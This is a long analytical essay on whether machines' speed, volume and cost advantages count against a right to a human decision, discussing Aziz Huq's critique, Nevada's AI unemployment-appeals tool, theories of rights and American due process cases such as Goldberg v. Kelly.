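# Does machine efficiency carry weight in arguments about a right to a human decision?

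## What the efficiency gap is, and the ways it could bear on a right

A right to a human decision is a claim to have a person decide one's case, or at least review a machine's decision about it. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of this right, reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of it, including the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States. Some legal scholars are less sure. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more strongly on a human as the stakes rise, given the evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that every ground offered for the right has failed, from accuracy to dignity, and argues that the law should foster human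 agency by other means. The question about efficiency comes from Huq (2020), who accepted in *A Right to a Human Decision* that there is an "efficiency gap" between machines and people, but questioned whether it matters to an inquiry into rights.

In Nevada, a worker who loses her job and is refused unemployment benefit can appeal to a state employee called a referee, who holds a hearing, takes the evidence and writes a ruling. AP (2026) reported in March 2026 that the state's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run AI tool for these appeals. According to officials cited in The Nevada Independent, the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, while the process without AI takes between ten minutes and several hours.

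Suppose, to simplify the numbers, that a machine could settle her appeal in one second with nobody checking it, and that a referee would need half an hour. The machine would be 1,800 times faster. If that gap gives the state any reason to refuse her the referee, then it has normative weight, meaning that it counts as a reason for or against what someone ought to do, or what the state owes her.

### Speed, volume and cost, kept apart from accuracy

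The efficiency gap is the advantage of machines over people in speed, in the number of cases they handle and in the cost of each decision. These advantages usually occur together, but not always. An agency that hires twice as many referees doubles its volume without reducing the time it takes to write each ruling. A machine can be fast from its first day but expensive per decision for a long time, because the agency pays to build it before it decides any cases. AP put the total price of Nevada's tool at $2.6 million, which works out to $2,600 per appeal over a thousand appeals, or $26 over a hundred thousand.

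These gains also benefit different people. Speed helps the woman, who may have rent to pay. Volume helps the people behind her in the queue. Lower cost helps whoever funds the agency, and she may receive none of the savings.

The accuracy gap, which is separate from the efficiency gap, is any difference in how often machines and people decide wrongly. Its size and direction cannot be inferred from how quickly each decides. *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales 2023), a lecture by a justice of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, lists efficiency and accuracy as two distinct benefits of automating government, and describes a case in which a computer read a tax return quickly and cheaply but wrongly. A taxpayer had entered a loss in the return's free-text space instead of the box that the tax authority wanted. The authority's computer read each box separately, so one part of the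 return looked wrong, and the authority argued that this amounted to a deliberate inaccuracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that a document in English does not change its meaning because a computer reads it, and that the computer had made a mistake. In Nevada, AP reported that the tool's accuracy was below what the agency wanted, which prolonged a rollout that the agency had been considering since the summer of 2024 and delayed the tool's use on any claimant.

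### What the arithmetic can and cannot settle

If the agency has 100,000 appeals and officials spend half an hour on each, the work takes 50,000 hours, a full year for 25 officials working 2,000 hours each. At one second per appeal, the machine takes 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours. If an official costs the state $40 an hour (a figure chosen only for the example), the human decisions cost $2 million.

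The agency could use those hours to hold longer hearings in difficult appeals or clear last year's claims, or it could return the money saved to taxpayers. Anyone who asks for a referee in every case should be able to say which of these they would give up.

The calculation settles very little about entitlement. It gives the same total whether the files concern parking fines or child custody, so it leaves out whatever makes a human decision matter more in one case than in the other. Sales doubts that photographing a number plate and posting a fine affronts anyone's dignity, at least if the driver can challenge it. But he also notes that fairness sometimes requires an oral hearing, partly out of respect for the person as someone able to explain herself. That respect is a process value, a good found in how a decision is made, separate from its result. The total of 50,000 hours also falls on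 the agency, while each appellant asks for only half an hour, and her request is no larger because 99,999 other people make it too. Using the total to justify refusing her requires a further premise, such as that the state may withhold something from a person because giving it to everyone in her position is expensive. That premise may be true, but it is a moral claim that the calculation can't establish.

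The efficiency gap is also smaller for real files than in the example. In Nevada, a referee still checks the draft. An official interviewed for Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) allowed two minutes for the machine and three to five for the check, but an agency spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes. For 100,000 files, three-minute checks take 5,000 hours of human time, while 30-minute checks take 50,000, as many as the officials in the example needed to decide every file themselves. Sales makes the general point that efficiency gains shrink as human involvement grows. The size of the gap therefore depends both on the machine and on how much of the human decision an agency has already chosen to keep.

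The machine's side of the comparison is changing quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. On one science exam, the cost of a 75% score fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

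Once machine decisions are nearly free, the saving per file is about what the official costs, and further price falls barely change it. The cost argument for the machine therefore doesn't grow 13 times stronger every year. If the official costs $20 a file, a machine at 30 cents saves $19.70 and a machine at four hundredths of a cent saves a little under $20. The ratio between the two costs rises from 67 to one to 50,000 to one, while the saving rises by about 30 cents. Falling prices still matter because they widen the range of complicated files that an agency can afford to hand over.

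### How strong a right is against a saving

If the woman does have a right to a referee, how much an efficiency gain could count against it depends on what a right is. In *Two Conceptions of Rights*, Brink (2023) distinguishes two uses of the word that are easy to confuse. A right can be an input to an argument, a weighty reason that usually decides the matter but sometimes loses. It can also be the outcome, the claim that deserves to win once everything relevant has been considered. In the outcome sense, efficiency trivially cannot override a right, because any weight efficiency had was already counted in reaching that outcome. People who say that rights are not for sale are often relying on this trivial truth. The dispute worth having is about how strongly a right counts against efficiency while the two are still being weighed.

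Robert Nozick's account of rights is the most resistant to arguments from efficiency. He understood rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal, however good the goal is. Essential Scholars (2022), an introduction to Nozick's thought, describes them as the boundary conditions of justified action and traces them to the fact that people lead separate lives. If the woman's claim is a constraint of this kind, the agency may look for savings elsewhere but may not override her claim to get them. Saving fifty thousand hours would justify overriding it no more than saving one hour would, and a benefit to other people would not compensate her for what she loses. However, the theory does not establish that she has this right, only how strong the right is once someone has argued for it on other grounds.

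Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps over majority preference and collective goals. A saving to the treasury is a collective goal, so it loses to a right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one right can also outrank another, as a jack beats a seven within the trump suit. If every appellant has a right to a ruling before the rent falls due, then the half-hour a referee spends on one appellant delays others with the same right, and the agency can argue from rights instead of money. Whether it does so in good faith depends a good deal on why there are so few referees, because a state that could hire more and prefers not to has created the conflict itself.

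On Joseph Raz's theory, efficiency could matter earlier, when we ask whether the right exists. Zanghellini (2017) explains in *Raz on rights* that, on this theory, a person has a right only if one of her interests is important enough to place others under a duty. If competing considerations outweigh the interest, there is no right. If they outweigh it only on some occasions, the core right remains, but some of the narrower rights that might have followed from it do not. For example, every appellant might have a right to a fair hearing, while a right to a human referee might follow when the state refuses benefits altogether but not when it corrects a payment by two dollars. Raz held that once a right exists, it gives others an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard certain other reasons. The referee's wish to go home early would then not count, though a flood in the building still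 might.

Robert Alexy treated most constitutional rights as principles, meaning norms that require something to be "realised to the greatest extent possible", given what the law and the facts allow. When principles collide, a court decides which prevails in the circumstances, and its decision becomes a rule for cases of that type. A saving of 50,000 hours plainly counts in that decision, but it is less clear which side it favours. Efficient machines make a referee look inefficient by comparison. The hours they free on easy appeals also make it more feasible to provide referees for the hard ones. Zanghellini reports that followers of this approach also recognise a core in each right that resists balancing, so hardly any competing reason justifies a very serious interference.

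A threshold right falls between Nozick's constraint and Alexy's balance. It holds against ordinary gains but gives way when enough is at stake. In Brink's example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, though one might hesitate to say the same if the number saved were enormous. Brink agrees that rights can give way like this but rejects a fixed threshold, because it gives great importance to tiny differences on either side of it and none to large differences elsewhere. Efficiency raises a further problem, because the 50,000 hours consist of 100,000 small savings, and no one would suffer a disaster by losing any one of them. A defender of the right can reply that small conveniences never add up to the kind of stake that overrides a serious claim, and that the state should have to identify someone with a great deal to lose, such as a claimant who faces eviction while waiting in the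 queue.

Someone who justifiably overrides a right may still owe something to the person who holds it. Brink imagines a hunter who breaks into an empty cabin to telephone for an ambulance. The break-in is justified, but the hunter still owes the owner an explanation, an apology and payment for any damage. Similarly, an agency with a good excuse for skipping the referee might still owe the woman something, perhaps clear reasons and a quick way to correct a mistake.

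### Ways the gap can enter an argument

People who appeal to efficiency, or argue against it, often use the same fact to make different arguments. At least six of these are worth distinguishing.

- The gap has no weight. In a British tax case that Sales describes, a computer had issued a £100 penalty for a late return. The tribunal noted that Parliament had expressly let computers make social security decisions, in an act of 1998, and had made no such provision for tax penalties, which the statute left to an officer. It concluded that the automated penalty was not permissible. The argument turned on who had the power to decide, and the price of a decision has no place in an argument of that form. Parliament later changed the law.
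- The gap is a cost to balance. The hours that a human decision consumes go on one side and the claimant's interest in having it goes on the other. To run this argument one has to say how much the interest is worth, and to count only the extra cost of the person.
- The gap is part of what a right demands. If the woman has a right to a timely ruling, speed serves her own entitlement and not just the agency's budget. The argument runs out once the ruling is timely, however: for someone whose rent is due in three weeks, an answer in one second is hardly better than an answer in one week. Cost has no role in it except through delay.
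- The gap limits what people can do. If a decision must come faster than any person can react, or if there are more decisions than people to make them, nobody can have a duty to provide a human one. This is a claim about impossibility, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about expense. Twenty-five officials can decide 100,000 appeals in a year.
- The gap stands in for accuracy. "The machine does it better" may mean faster or may mean with fewer errors, and a speaker can slide from one to the other without noticing. Sometimes there is an honest link, as when an agency spends the hours saved on closer checking. It still takes evidence about error rates to show it.
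- The gap counts against the machine. In 28 hours of work an official who has misread a rule gets 56 files wrong. The machine with the same misreading gets through all 100,000. Speed and volume, which were advantages a moment ago, now measure how far a fault spreads before anyone catches it.

### Where the person stands, and what the right asks for

Writers on automation describe a person's role in a process in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each decision. A human on the loop supervises and can stop the machine, but lets most decisions pass (Sales calls this "over the loop"). A human out of the loop takes no part while the machine runs. Nevada's referee, who checks the draft before issuing a final ruling, is in the loop. Sales classes Europe's rule on solely automated decisions as "over the loop" because it provides for human intervention on request. The United Kingdom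 has applied its own, more permissive version of the rule since 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

These labels describe a person's position in the process but not much of what the person does there. Sales cites the Swedish student finance board, where the system makes some loan repayment decisions entirely by itself, but the law requires officers to take responsibility for them, edit the standard wording and sign. It is hard to say whether those officers are in the loop. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, finds the same problem in European law, whose categories fit poorly with the many systems that assist officials without replacing them. For the person awaiting the decision, a more useful test is meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the information, authority and time to change the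 outcome. A decision without such review is solely automated, even if a person signs it. The efficiency gap bears most directly on the reviewer's time, since every minute of review reduces the saving.

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms of the right: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the machine in favour of a person, and a right to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), a proposal for vetting AI projects, contains an example of the opt-out. It includes a question for developers about whether people will be able to leave the interaction and "revert to human intervention" if they feel their dignity is at risk.

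How much of the machine's time saving each form of the right gives up depends mostly on how many people use it. If 5% of appellants contest the machine's ruling, half-hour reviews take 2,500 hours. If 20% opt out at the start, the agency needs 10,000 hours. Keeping machines out of benefit appeals entirely takes all 50,000. Agencies can reduce the 2,500 hours further. Sales outlines a process in which a dissatisfied claimant would fill in a longer form and the system would look again before the file reached a person.

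A right to contest costs little, though, because few people exercise it. Sales remarks that drivers rarely challenge a parking fine. Some of them presumably accept that they parked badly, but others may not know they can challenge it or have the energy to do so. Uncomfortably, the saving is the same in either case. A ban on machine decisions protects people who would never have asked for a human one, but it also makes the woman in Nevada wait for a human even if, with her rent due, she would rather have the answer in one second.

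## Aziz Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that gathered its data from the web. The check had flagged her by mistake, and this came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq, who takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, presents it as perhaps the most powerful expression of the worry behind a right to a human decision. He still concludes that the state owes people in Taylor's position a better machine.

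Huq asks what could justify creating such a right, whatever its legal form. He considers only decisions by which the state hands out benefits or coerces people, because a mistake there can deprive someone of income or liberty. He is also looking for a general right, and he concedes that some of the arguments he rejects as grounds for one could support a human decision in particular settings.

### How machines and people differ

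Huq compares how machines and people reason, how often they err and how much they can handle. They reason less alike than the term "neural network" suggests. Machine learning adjusts a mathematical function to fit the data as closely as possible, which is more like statistical regression than the workings of a brain. Huq draws no moral conclusion from this difference. He does see what he calls "normative salience" in error and capacity, but not necessarily in ways that support a right to a human decision.

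Huq describes people as prone to bias and to noise, meaning random variation between decisions that ought to match. Machines pick up prejudice from the data people give them, but they can make some predictions more accurately than any person. Huq thinks the law should aim to improve what the state does over time. Machines have a lot of room to improve, so a right to a human decision might hold back useful change. He sees no reason to prefer the human unless machine errors are harder to correct than human ones. This argument concerns accuracy, so it would apply equally to a slow and expensive machine.

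Huq observes that people can't run as fast as a car drives, do sums as fast as a pocket calculator or see as far unaided as with a telescope. New technologies regularly change the scale of what people can do, so greater capacity doesn't set machine learning apart. This seems to imply that faster machine decisions don't give anyone a right to slower ones, just as the arrival of cars didn't give anyone a right to slower transport.

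That is a good answer to anyone who finds speed sinister in itself, but it is a weaker reason for setting scale aside. The driver, the accountant and the astronomer use their devices for their own purposes and decide for themselves what to do with the results, whereas a housing authority used the background check on Taylor. The speed of cars also changed what people owe one another, because governments responded to it with speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance. A telescope raises a question about rights when someone points it at a neighbour's bedroom rather than the moon, because it shows what the naked eye would miss. None of these changes gave anyone a right to the slower method, so the comparison supports Huq's conclusion about that right, but it also suggests that a jump in scale can create new claims of other kinds.

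Huq adds that machine learning can find patterns that no person would ever detect. In those cases, a right to a human decision means doing without the prediction, because a person could not make it even with more time.

### When a person has to act

Huq doubts that any decision is "based solely on automated processing", as the European rule puts it, because people choose a system's design, select and label its data, tune it and keep it running. If the right required only some human involvement, almost every system would satisfy it. To mean anything, he argues, the right must require human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has classified someone. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, a law article that criticises both sides of this debate, Cox (2026) calls that moment the "time of encounter".

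Huq then asks why the timing of human judgment should matter. If nobody can say, the right comes down to something like an aesthetic preference. Whatever the moral answer is, timing greatly affects how much human work each case takes. Suppose that designing and testing a system takes 10,000 hours of expert work. That comes to six minutes per appeal over 100,000 appeals, and 36 seconds over a million. People who ask for a human at the time of encounter are asking for work like the half-hour a referee spends on an appeal after the machine has ruled, which stays at half an hour however many people appeal. Much of the efficiency gap therefore comes from moving human judgment to before anyone's case arrives.

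### Accuracy, dignity and the chance to answer

Huq considers four possible grounds for the right, the first of which is accuracy. The US Supreme Court has said that legal process exists to minimise the risk of mistakes, but it has not promised any individual a true result. It treats accuracy as a property of a whole system over many cases. Huq argues that, by this measure, machines will often do better than people at tasks both can perform, and his evidence includes a study of bail decisions. Errors that fall more heavily on one race trouble him a good deal, but he classes them as a problem of equality and thinks that returning decisions to error-prone officials would not solve it.

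The second ground is the interests of the person whose case is being decided. She may want to take part in the decision even if nothing she does will change it, which is the kind of process value that the philosopher John Tasioulas defends. Huq looks for this interest in existing law and finds less of it than he expected. The American right to counsel, for example, protects a defendant's choice of lawyer, but most defendants then let the lawyer speak for them. He is equally doubtful about dignity. An official in a crowded welfare office who judges a claimant in a few minutes may humiliate or dislike her, while a machine does not judge her character. Officials may also show mercy, but nobody is entitled to it.

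The point about dignity is fair, but the official in Huq's example is brusque and humiliating partly because the state has given him too many claimants. A fairer test would compare the machine with an official who has half an hour to spare, and the result would be much less obvious.

Taylor's own complaint was more practical, that she could have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked her. Huq answers that adding a person to a good system may produce more errors than it removes. He regards the federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow them, differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. In other research he cites, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions worse.

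Huq considers letting only people whom the machine has refused ask for a human decision. He imagines that appeals would come both from the Catherine Taylors, whom the machine wrongly refused, and from "Elizabeth Taylors", whom it rightly refused and who are willing to misrepresent the facts. The reviewer can't easily tell them apart, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

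In an invented example, a machine refuses 1,000 housing applications, 50 of them wrongly. A hundred people appeal, and 30 of them have a good case. If the reviewer reverses 24 of the 30 mistaken refusals and 14 of the 70 correct ones, the total number of errors falls from 50 to 40. If the reviewer is easier to persuade and reverses 28 of the 70, it rises to 54. So Huq's objection depends on how often reviewers accept a bad case, which will differ between offices, and on how much each kind of mistake matters. He is right that a home granted in error is one that someone in need does not get. But if refusing a deserving family is twice as bad as housing an undeserving one, even the more persuadable reviewer does more good than harm.

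Huq also replies that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so anything new that a claimant wants to say may be irrelevant. This answers someone who wants the agency to consider her unusual circumstances, but not Taylor, who complained that the machine had got an old fact wrong. Even a strict rule gives the wrong answer when it is applied to a false record.

Finally, Huq thinks that because officials have limited time, they will usually do more good by testing the whole system than by reopening single cases. This is an argument from efficiency, though he had earlier questioned whether the efficiency gap matters to rights. The argument is sensible where one faulty data source has caused hundreds of mistakes. But the agency still has to find out that the source is faulty, and Huq allows that individual complaints may help to reveal it.

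### The quality of the state's reasons

The third ground concerns how the state decides, whatever the effect on the person. One version holds that the state must have reasons when it acts against someone. Huq replies that it often gives none. The police stop people in the street without explanation, and the Supreme Court rarely explains why it refuses to hear an appeal. He also thinks that machine decisions contain more reasoning than people notice, because the designers chose the system's aims and the evidence it would use before it was applied to anyone. Reasons written into code are harder to change afterwards to favour a particular applicant.

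That seems right about the reasons for having a rule. The designers could probably have explained why a housing authority should check applicants' backgrounds, but that would not have told Taylor why the check had flagged her.

A second version holds that the state should judge people as individuals, not by statistics about people like them. Huq illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees blue has a different kind of evidence. Her belief, unlike the owner's, is sensitive to the truth, because she would have seen red if the screen had been red.

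The difference matters when the state assigns blame. If it punishes people because of the group they belong to, they will be punished however they behave, so the threat gives them no reason to behave well. Huq accepts this but replies that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's, that most government uses of machine learning predict the future instead of assigning blame, and that a machine can also use individual evidence. His first reply is too quick, because individuals also have an interest in being able to avoid punishment by obeying the law, and a system that punishes people based on statistics takes that ability away. His other two replies are stronger, and they limit the objection to certain ways of using machines.

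### Cheap decisions and the reach of the state

The fourth ground concerns the wider effects of machine decisions, beyond the single case. Huq observes that efficiency counts against the machine here, because relying only on machines lowers the marginal cost of using a state power, meaning the cost of using it one more time. A right to a human decision would make the power harder to use. His example is a drone that selects and kills its targets without a human operator. If keeping a person involved led an army to use such weapons less, without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks there might be an obligation to keep one.

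The same thing can happen with letters about benefit fraud. Suppose an agency has $2 million a year to check claimants and each check costs $20 in officials' time. It can check 100,000 people. A machine reduces the cost to $2, so the same budget covers a million. Suppose too that the machine wrongly accuses 1% of the people it checks, where officials wrongly accused 5%. Each person checked is less likely to be wrongly accused than before, but the number of innocent people accused doubles, from 5,000 a year to 10,000. A comparison of error rates would not show this increase. The higher cost also gave the agency a reason to begin with the people it suspected.

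Huq says that whether friction is desirable depends on the activity. Lobel mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Colleen Chien to clear old criminal records automatically, which would spare people the paperwork when they are entitled to a fresh start but seldom manage to claim one. Automation would increase relief there, just as it increases accusations in the fraud example.

He also denies that friction can support an individual right, because whether the state slows down would depend on who happened to use the right, and he sees more direct ways to limit power. This reply is strong against a right to contest but weaker against a ban on machine decisions, because a ban would bring back the old cost in every case. But a legislature could get much of the same effect without employing any reviewers. It could cap the number of checks, or make the agency pay $1,000 to everyone it wrongly accuses.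 In the example that would come to $10 million a year, five times the budget for the checks, and the agency would quickly become more careful. So the growth in cheap decisions is a strong reason to restrain the state in some way, but a weaker reason to require human involvement.

Huq treats other wider effects similarly. He accepts that officials may trust a machine too much (automation bias), but in 2020 he found no strong evidence of this for machine learning and thought frequent audits could guard against it. He also accepts that machine learning may give governments and large companies more power over everyone else. He doubts that scattered individuals could reverse this with a procedural right, since half a century of such rights in criminal justice has done little to reduce the state's power.

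### The right he would put in its place

Huq ends by tentatively suggesting a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. For him, a well-calibrated tool does not rely on flawed training data, meets the ordinary standards of its industry and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense, in which a forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates as 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Huq leaves most of the detail to later work.

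On this view, the important question for Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. A system that is right 99% of the time and passes every audit still makes 1,000 mistakes over 100,000 applications, and none of those applicants could complain that it was badly calibrated. Huq compares them to people whom juries wrongly convict, since a legal system that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty accepts that some convictions will be mistaken. But accepting that mistakes will happen is different from leaving a known one in place, and the mistake about Taylor was known as soon as somebody looked. Most people would expect a court that learned of a wrongful conviction to do something about it, although the Supreme Court has left open whether the Constitution gives a prisoner a right to release for innocence alone.

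The two rights also differ in cost, which Huq does not discuss. An audit costs roughly the same whether the system decides a thousand cases or a million, while human review costs more with every case. His preferred right therefore preserves nearly all of the machine's cost advantage, and a government would have a financial reason to prefer it even if the moral arguments for the two rights were equally good.

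Huq also limits machines to high-volume decisions for which the state has plenty of historical data, such as welfare and bail, and excludes most trials. He means this as a technical requirement, because a system with few past cases has little to learn from, but it also selects the areas of government where human decisions cost the most in total. His doubt about the efficiency gap is therefore narrower than it first sounds. He denies that greater capacity gives anyone a right to a human decision, but he doesn't show that efficiency is irrelevant to the choice between a human and a machine, and his own argument relies on it when he weighs the cost of review.

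Huq's warning that the right could block improvement applies only to a rule that keeps machines out. A right to contest a machine's decision leaves the machine in use and gives its developers a record of its mistakes.

### What AI has overtaken since 2020

Huq was writing about systems that sort people into categories or predict a measurable outcome. He said that the state should not use machines where it lacked historical data or had nothing definite to predict. This no longer describes what machines can do, because a language model can read a claimant's file, apply a written rule and draft reasons without having trained on earlier decisions under the same rule. A limit remains, however, because where nobody has a reliable measure of the right answer, it is still hard to check whether a machine's decision is good.

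He also remarked that the most sophisticated deep learning was performing tasks most children find easy, such as recognising speech and handwriting, and he called talk of machine judges "fanciful speculation". Cox points out that machines now write plausible legal opinions from ordinary written briefs, and that American judges have experimented with them when interpreting statutes.

The most important part of Huq's argument now in doubt is his exception for moral questions. He held that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, and he expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. His reason was largely that machines weren't capable of making them. Machines can now produce competent moral argument, so, as Cox observes, Huq's own reasoning may no longer support the exception. If the only test is whether a machine decides better than a person, a machine that reasons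 well about hard cases becomes a candidate for deciding them. Anyone who still wants to reserve those cases for people needs a reason that doesn't depend on machines' limitations.

### Better decisions and a duty to automate

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, welcomes this result. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), he restates Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. He argues that if machines work better "along relevant dimensions", there is at least a prima facie case (one that stands until rebutted) against any right to a lower-quality human decision.

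This changes Huq's proposal slightly, because Huq requires the machine to meet a standard, while Coglianese compares it with the human office. A poor machine can pass Coglianese's test if the office is even worse, and a machine that meets Huq's standard can fail it if the office is excellent. The result depends on which dimensions are relevant, and on whether speed is one of them. Coglianese suggests that it is when he says that people might prefer automated government to one that keeps them waiting years for a decision. He also mentions eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers, which apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. But unhappy eBay customers can shop elsewhere, whereas Taylor could apply only to the federal government. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right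 to machine decisions, at least in some fields.

Lobel thinks the law should now create a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. She would compare the two on criteria including accuracy, consistency, safety, speed, access, explainability and the chances of detecting failures. In her view, current law accounts for the risks of using AI but not the risks of continuing with existing practices.

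Lobel's main example is the driverless vehicle. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed it, and in September 2024 he vetoed a nearly identical one. Lobel approves of the vetoes because she thinks a human override could make the trucks more dangerous. She says the drivers' jobs are a serious but separate issue.

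If a driverless car halved journey times but crashed as often as human drivers do, few people would think the state had a duty to take human drivers off the road. The case would be far stronger if the car took longer but halved the number of deaths. Speed matters to Lobel's argument when it prevents a collision, as it does if the car brakes sooner than a tired driver would, but its weight then comes entirely from the lives it saves.

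Lobel reports that, according to the US road safety agency, human error causes 94% of serious crashes. This figure doesn't show whether driverless vehicles save lives, because it doesn't measure how often machines would be at fault. If a stretch of road sees 100 serious crashes a year, a driverless fleet might prevent 94 of them and cause 40 new ones, or prevent 94 and cause 120. A duty to automate has to rest on a comparison of human and driverless crashes per mile, on similar roads and in similar weather.

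Lobel's other transport example, aviation, mixes the two kinds of advantage. International rules let aircraft fly 1,000 feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot. Lobel offers this as proof that people accept automation when the stakes are high. The machine's accuracy also makes a gain in volume possible, because closer spacing lets more aircraft share the same sky.

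Elsewhere in her essay, Lobel's argument rests on speed alone. She reports that a program at the bank JPMorgan Chase interprets commercial loan agreements in seconds, a task on which legal professionals would spend 360,000 hours a year. This is an excellent reason for a bank to buy the program, but it is harder to see who would have a right that the bank use it, or what wrong the bank would do by continuing to pay lawyers. Her case for a duty, though strong where delay or error harms someone, is weak where the machine only saves its owner money.

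The Just Security essay *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* reaches a related conclusion from public law. It begins with efficiency, describing AI in government as a response to the problem of dispensing justice at scale. It then identifies three long-standing rights that may have to change. People have a right to reasonable decisions, but a good machine may reach its results on grounds that look bizarre to a lawyer. They have a right to a decision by a properly authorised official, and an official who simply defers to a machine has arguably handed the decision over. They also have a right to have their case considered on its merits, which prohibits an agency from binding itself to a rigid policy.

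The essay argues that respecting these rights will become harmful once machines are good enough that human intervention makes the result worse. It supports accepting a little more risk that machines will treat different cases alike in return for less risk that humans will treat like cases differently. It also argues that the law should focus less on whether an official kept an open mind, and more on how the agency bought the system, who tested it and what effects it is likely to have.

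The essay presents much of this as conjecture, and the argument applies only once the machines are good enough. Its example of a bizarre but excellent decision is a move that baffled expert observers, played by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Because a game of Go ends with a winner, everyone could eventually see that the move was a good one. An agency that decides housing applications can discover that it relied on a false record, but no later result will show whether it was right to put a large family ahead of a sick man.

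### What automation settles in advance

Cox develops this difficulty into an objection to the idea of a right to a better decision. People are often unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, a condition Cox calls normative uncertainty. It differs from disagreement because one person alone can feel it, and from the technical problem of getting a machine to follow instructions because the person doesn't know which instructions to give. Cox calls the promise of a better decision "cold comfort" while we remain unsure what better means.

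Cox's article begins, however, with some support for Huq, who had doubted that machines are more opaque than people. Cox imagines a conscientious judge equally torn between two theories of law. The case is easy under either theory, but the two lead to opposite answers. The judge might reasonably toss a coin, then write an opinion that gives the reasons for the winning side and omits the coin toss, because a ruling that mentioned it would be wrong under both theories. So even an ideal judge may publish reasons that differ from how the decision was actually made, and it is unfair to reject machines for doing the same.

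Building a machine usually means fixing its objective beforehand, which is a problem for its supporters. They may reply that somebody has to choose, and that it is better to choose openly and in advance. Cox answers that picking the theory one finds most convincing is irrational, partly because it ignores the stakes. Suppose a housing official is 60% confident that a rule requires her to refuse late applications and 40% confident that it lets her excuse them. If she wrongly excuses one, the agency loses an hour's work, but if she wrongly refuses one, a family sleeps in a car. An official who considered both possibilities would excuse the late application even though she believes the strict reading is probably correct, whereas a system with the strict reading built in would always refuse it.

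For Cox the central question is therefore the "scope of choice", meaning whether we should settle our uncertainty with one rule for many cases or case by case. The answer can vary by activity. A broad rule, chosen in advance, suits driving because there is no time to reflect in the second before a crash, and human drivers also rely on rules of thumb, such as not swerving for squirrels. But a court may exist partly to face the hard cases that a driver tries to avoid, so success with driverless cars is poor evidence for automating hearings, even if the cars turn out to be much safer than human drivers.

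This also changes how to interpret the efficiency gap. An agency that settles a hard question once and applies the answer to 100,000 people saves a lot of time by not asking the question again. Nothing is lost if the question really is settled, but otherwise the agency has saved time by treating its first guess as final. Keeping the question open would take the hours that a referee would have spent on it.

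The objection is to fixed objectives, and not every machine needs one. Cox notes that engineers are working on systems that remain uncertain about what people want and can answer "I don't know". Cox also thinks that machines may be able to help people with moral judgment. An agency could let such a system decide routine appeals and send doubtful ones to a referee. If 2% of 100,000 appeals were doubtful, half-hour hearings for those would take 1,000 hours, compared with 50,000 for hearing every appeal. But the system would have to recognise which appeals were doubtful, and the hardest to recognise would be those involving uncertainties its designers had never noticed.

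## American due process and the cost of a hearing

American courts were deciding how much a hearing is worth long before a machine could replace one. The Due Process Clauses of the US Constitution forbid the federal government and the states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. This often includes a hearing, which takes up officials' time. In the 1970s the Supreme Court repeatedly considered whether a government could skip or postpone a hearing, and how much the expense should count. In three of these cases, the government lost in 1970 and 1972 and won in 1976.

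### A hearing before the payments stop

Juan DeJesus received Home Relief, a form of public assistance in New York City. The city stopped his payments because he refused treatment for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. He was one of 20 people whose lawsuits became the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

When the recipients sued, the city could stop people's payments without warning. It then introduced a procedure in which a caseworker and a supervisor had to agree that someone was no longer eligible and send a letter giving their reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send that official a written statement but could not speak to them. Recipients could get a full hearing only after their payments had stopped.

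Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that a hearing after benefits had stopped came too late. A dismissed government employee or a taxpayer refused an exemption can usually manage until the dispute is settled. A welfare recipient may have nothing to live on, and the search for food and rent leaves her less able to argue with the welfare office. Before cutting off benefits, the city had to let recipients speak in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they could find one. The official in charge had to be impartial and give reasons. A written statement was not enough, because many recipients lacked the education to write effectively and a person who is speaking can respond to whatever seems to trouble the official.

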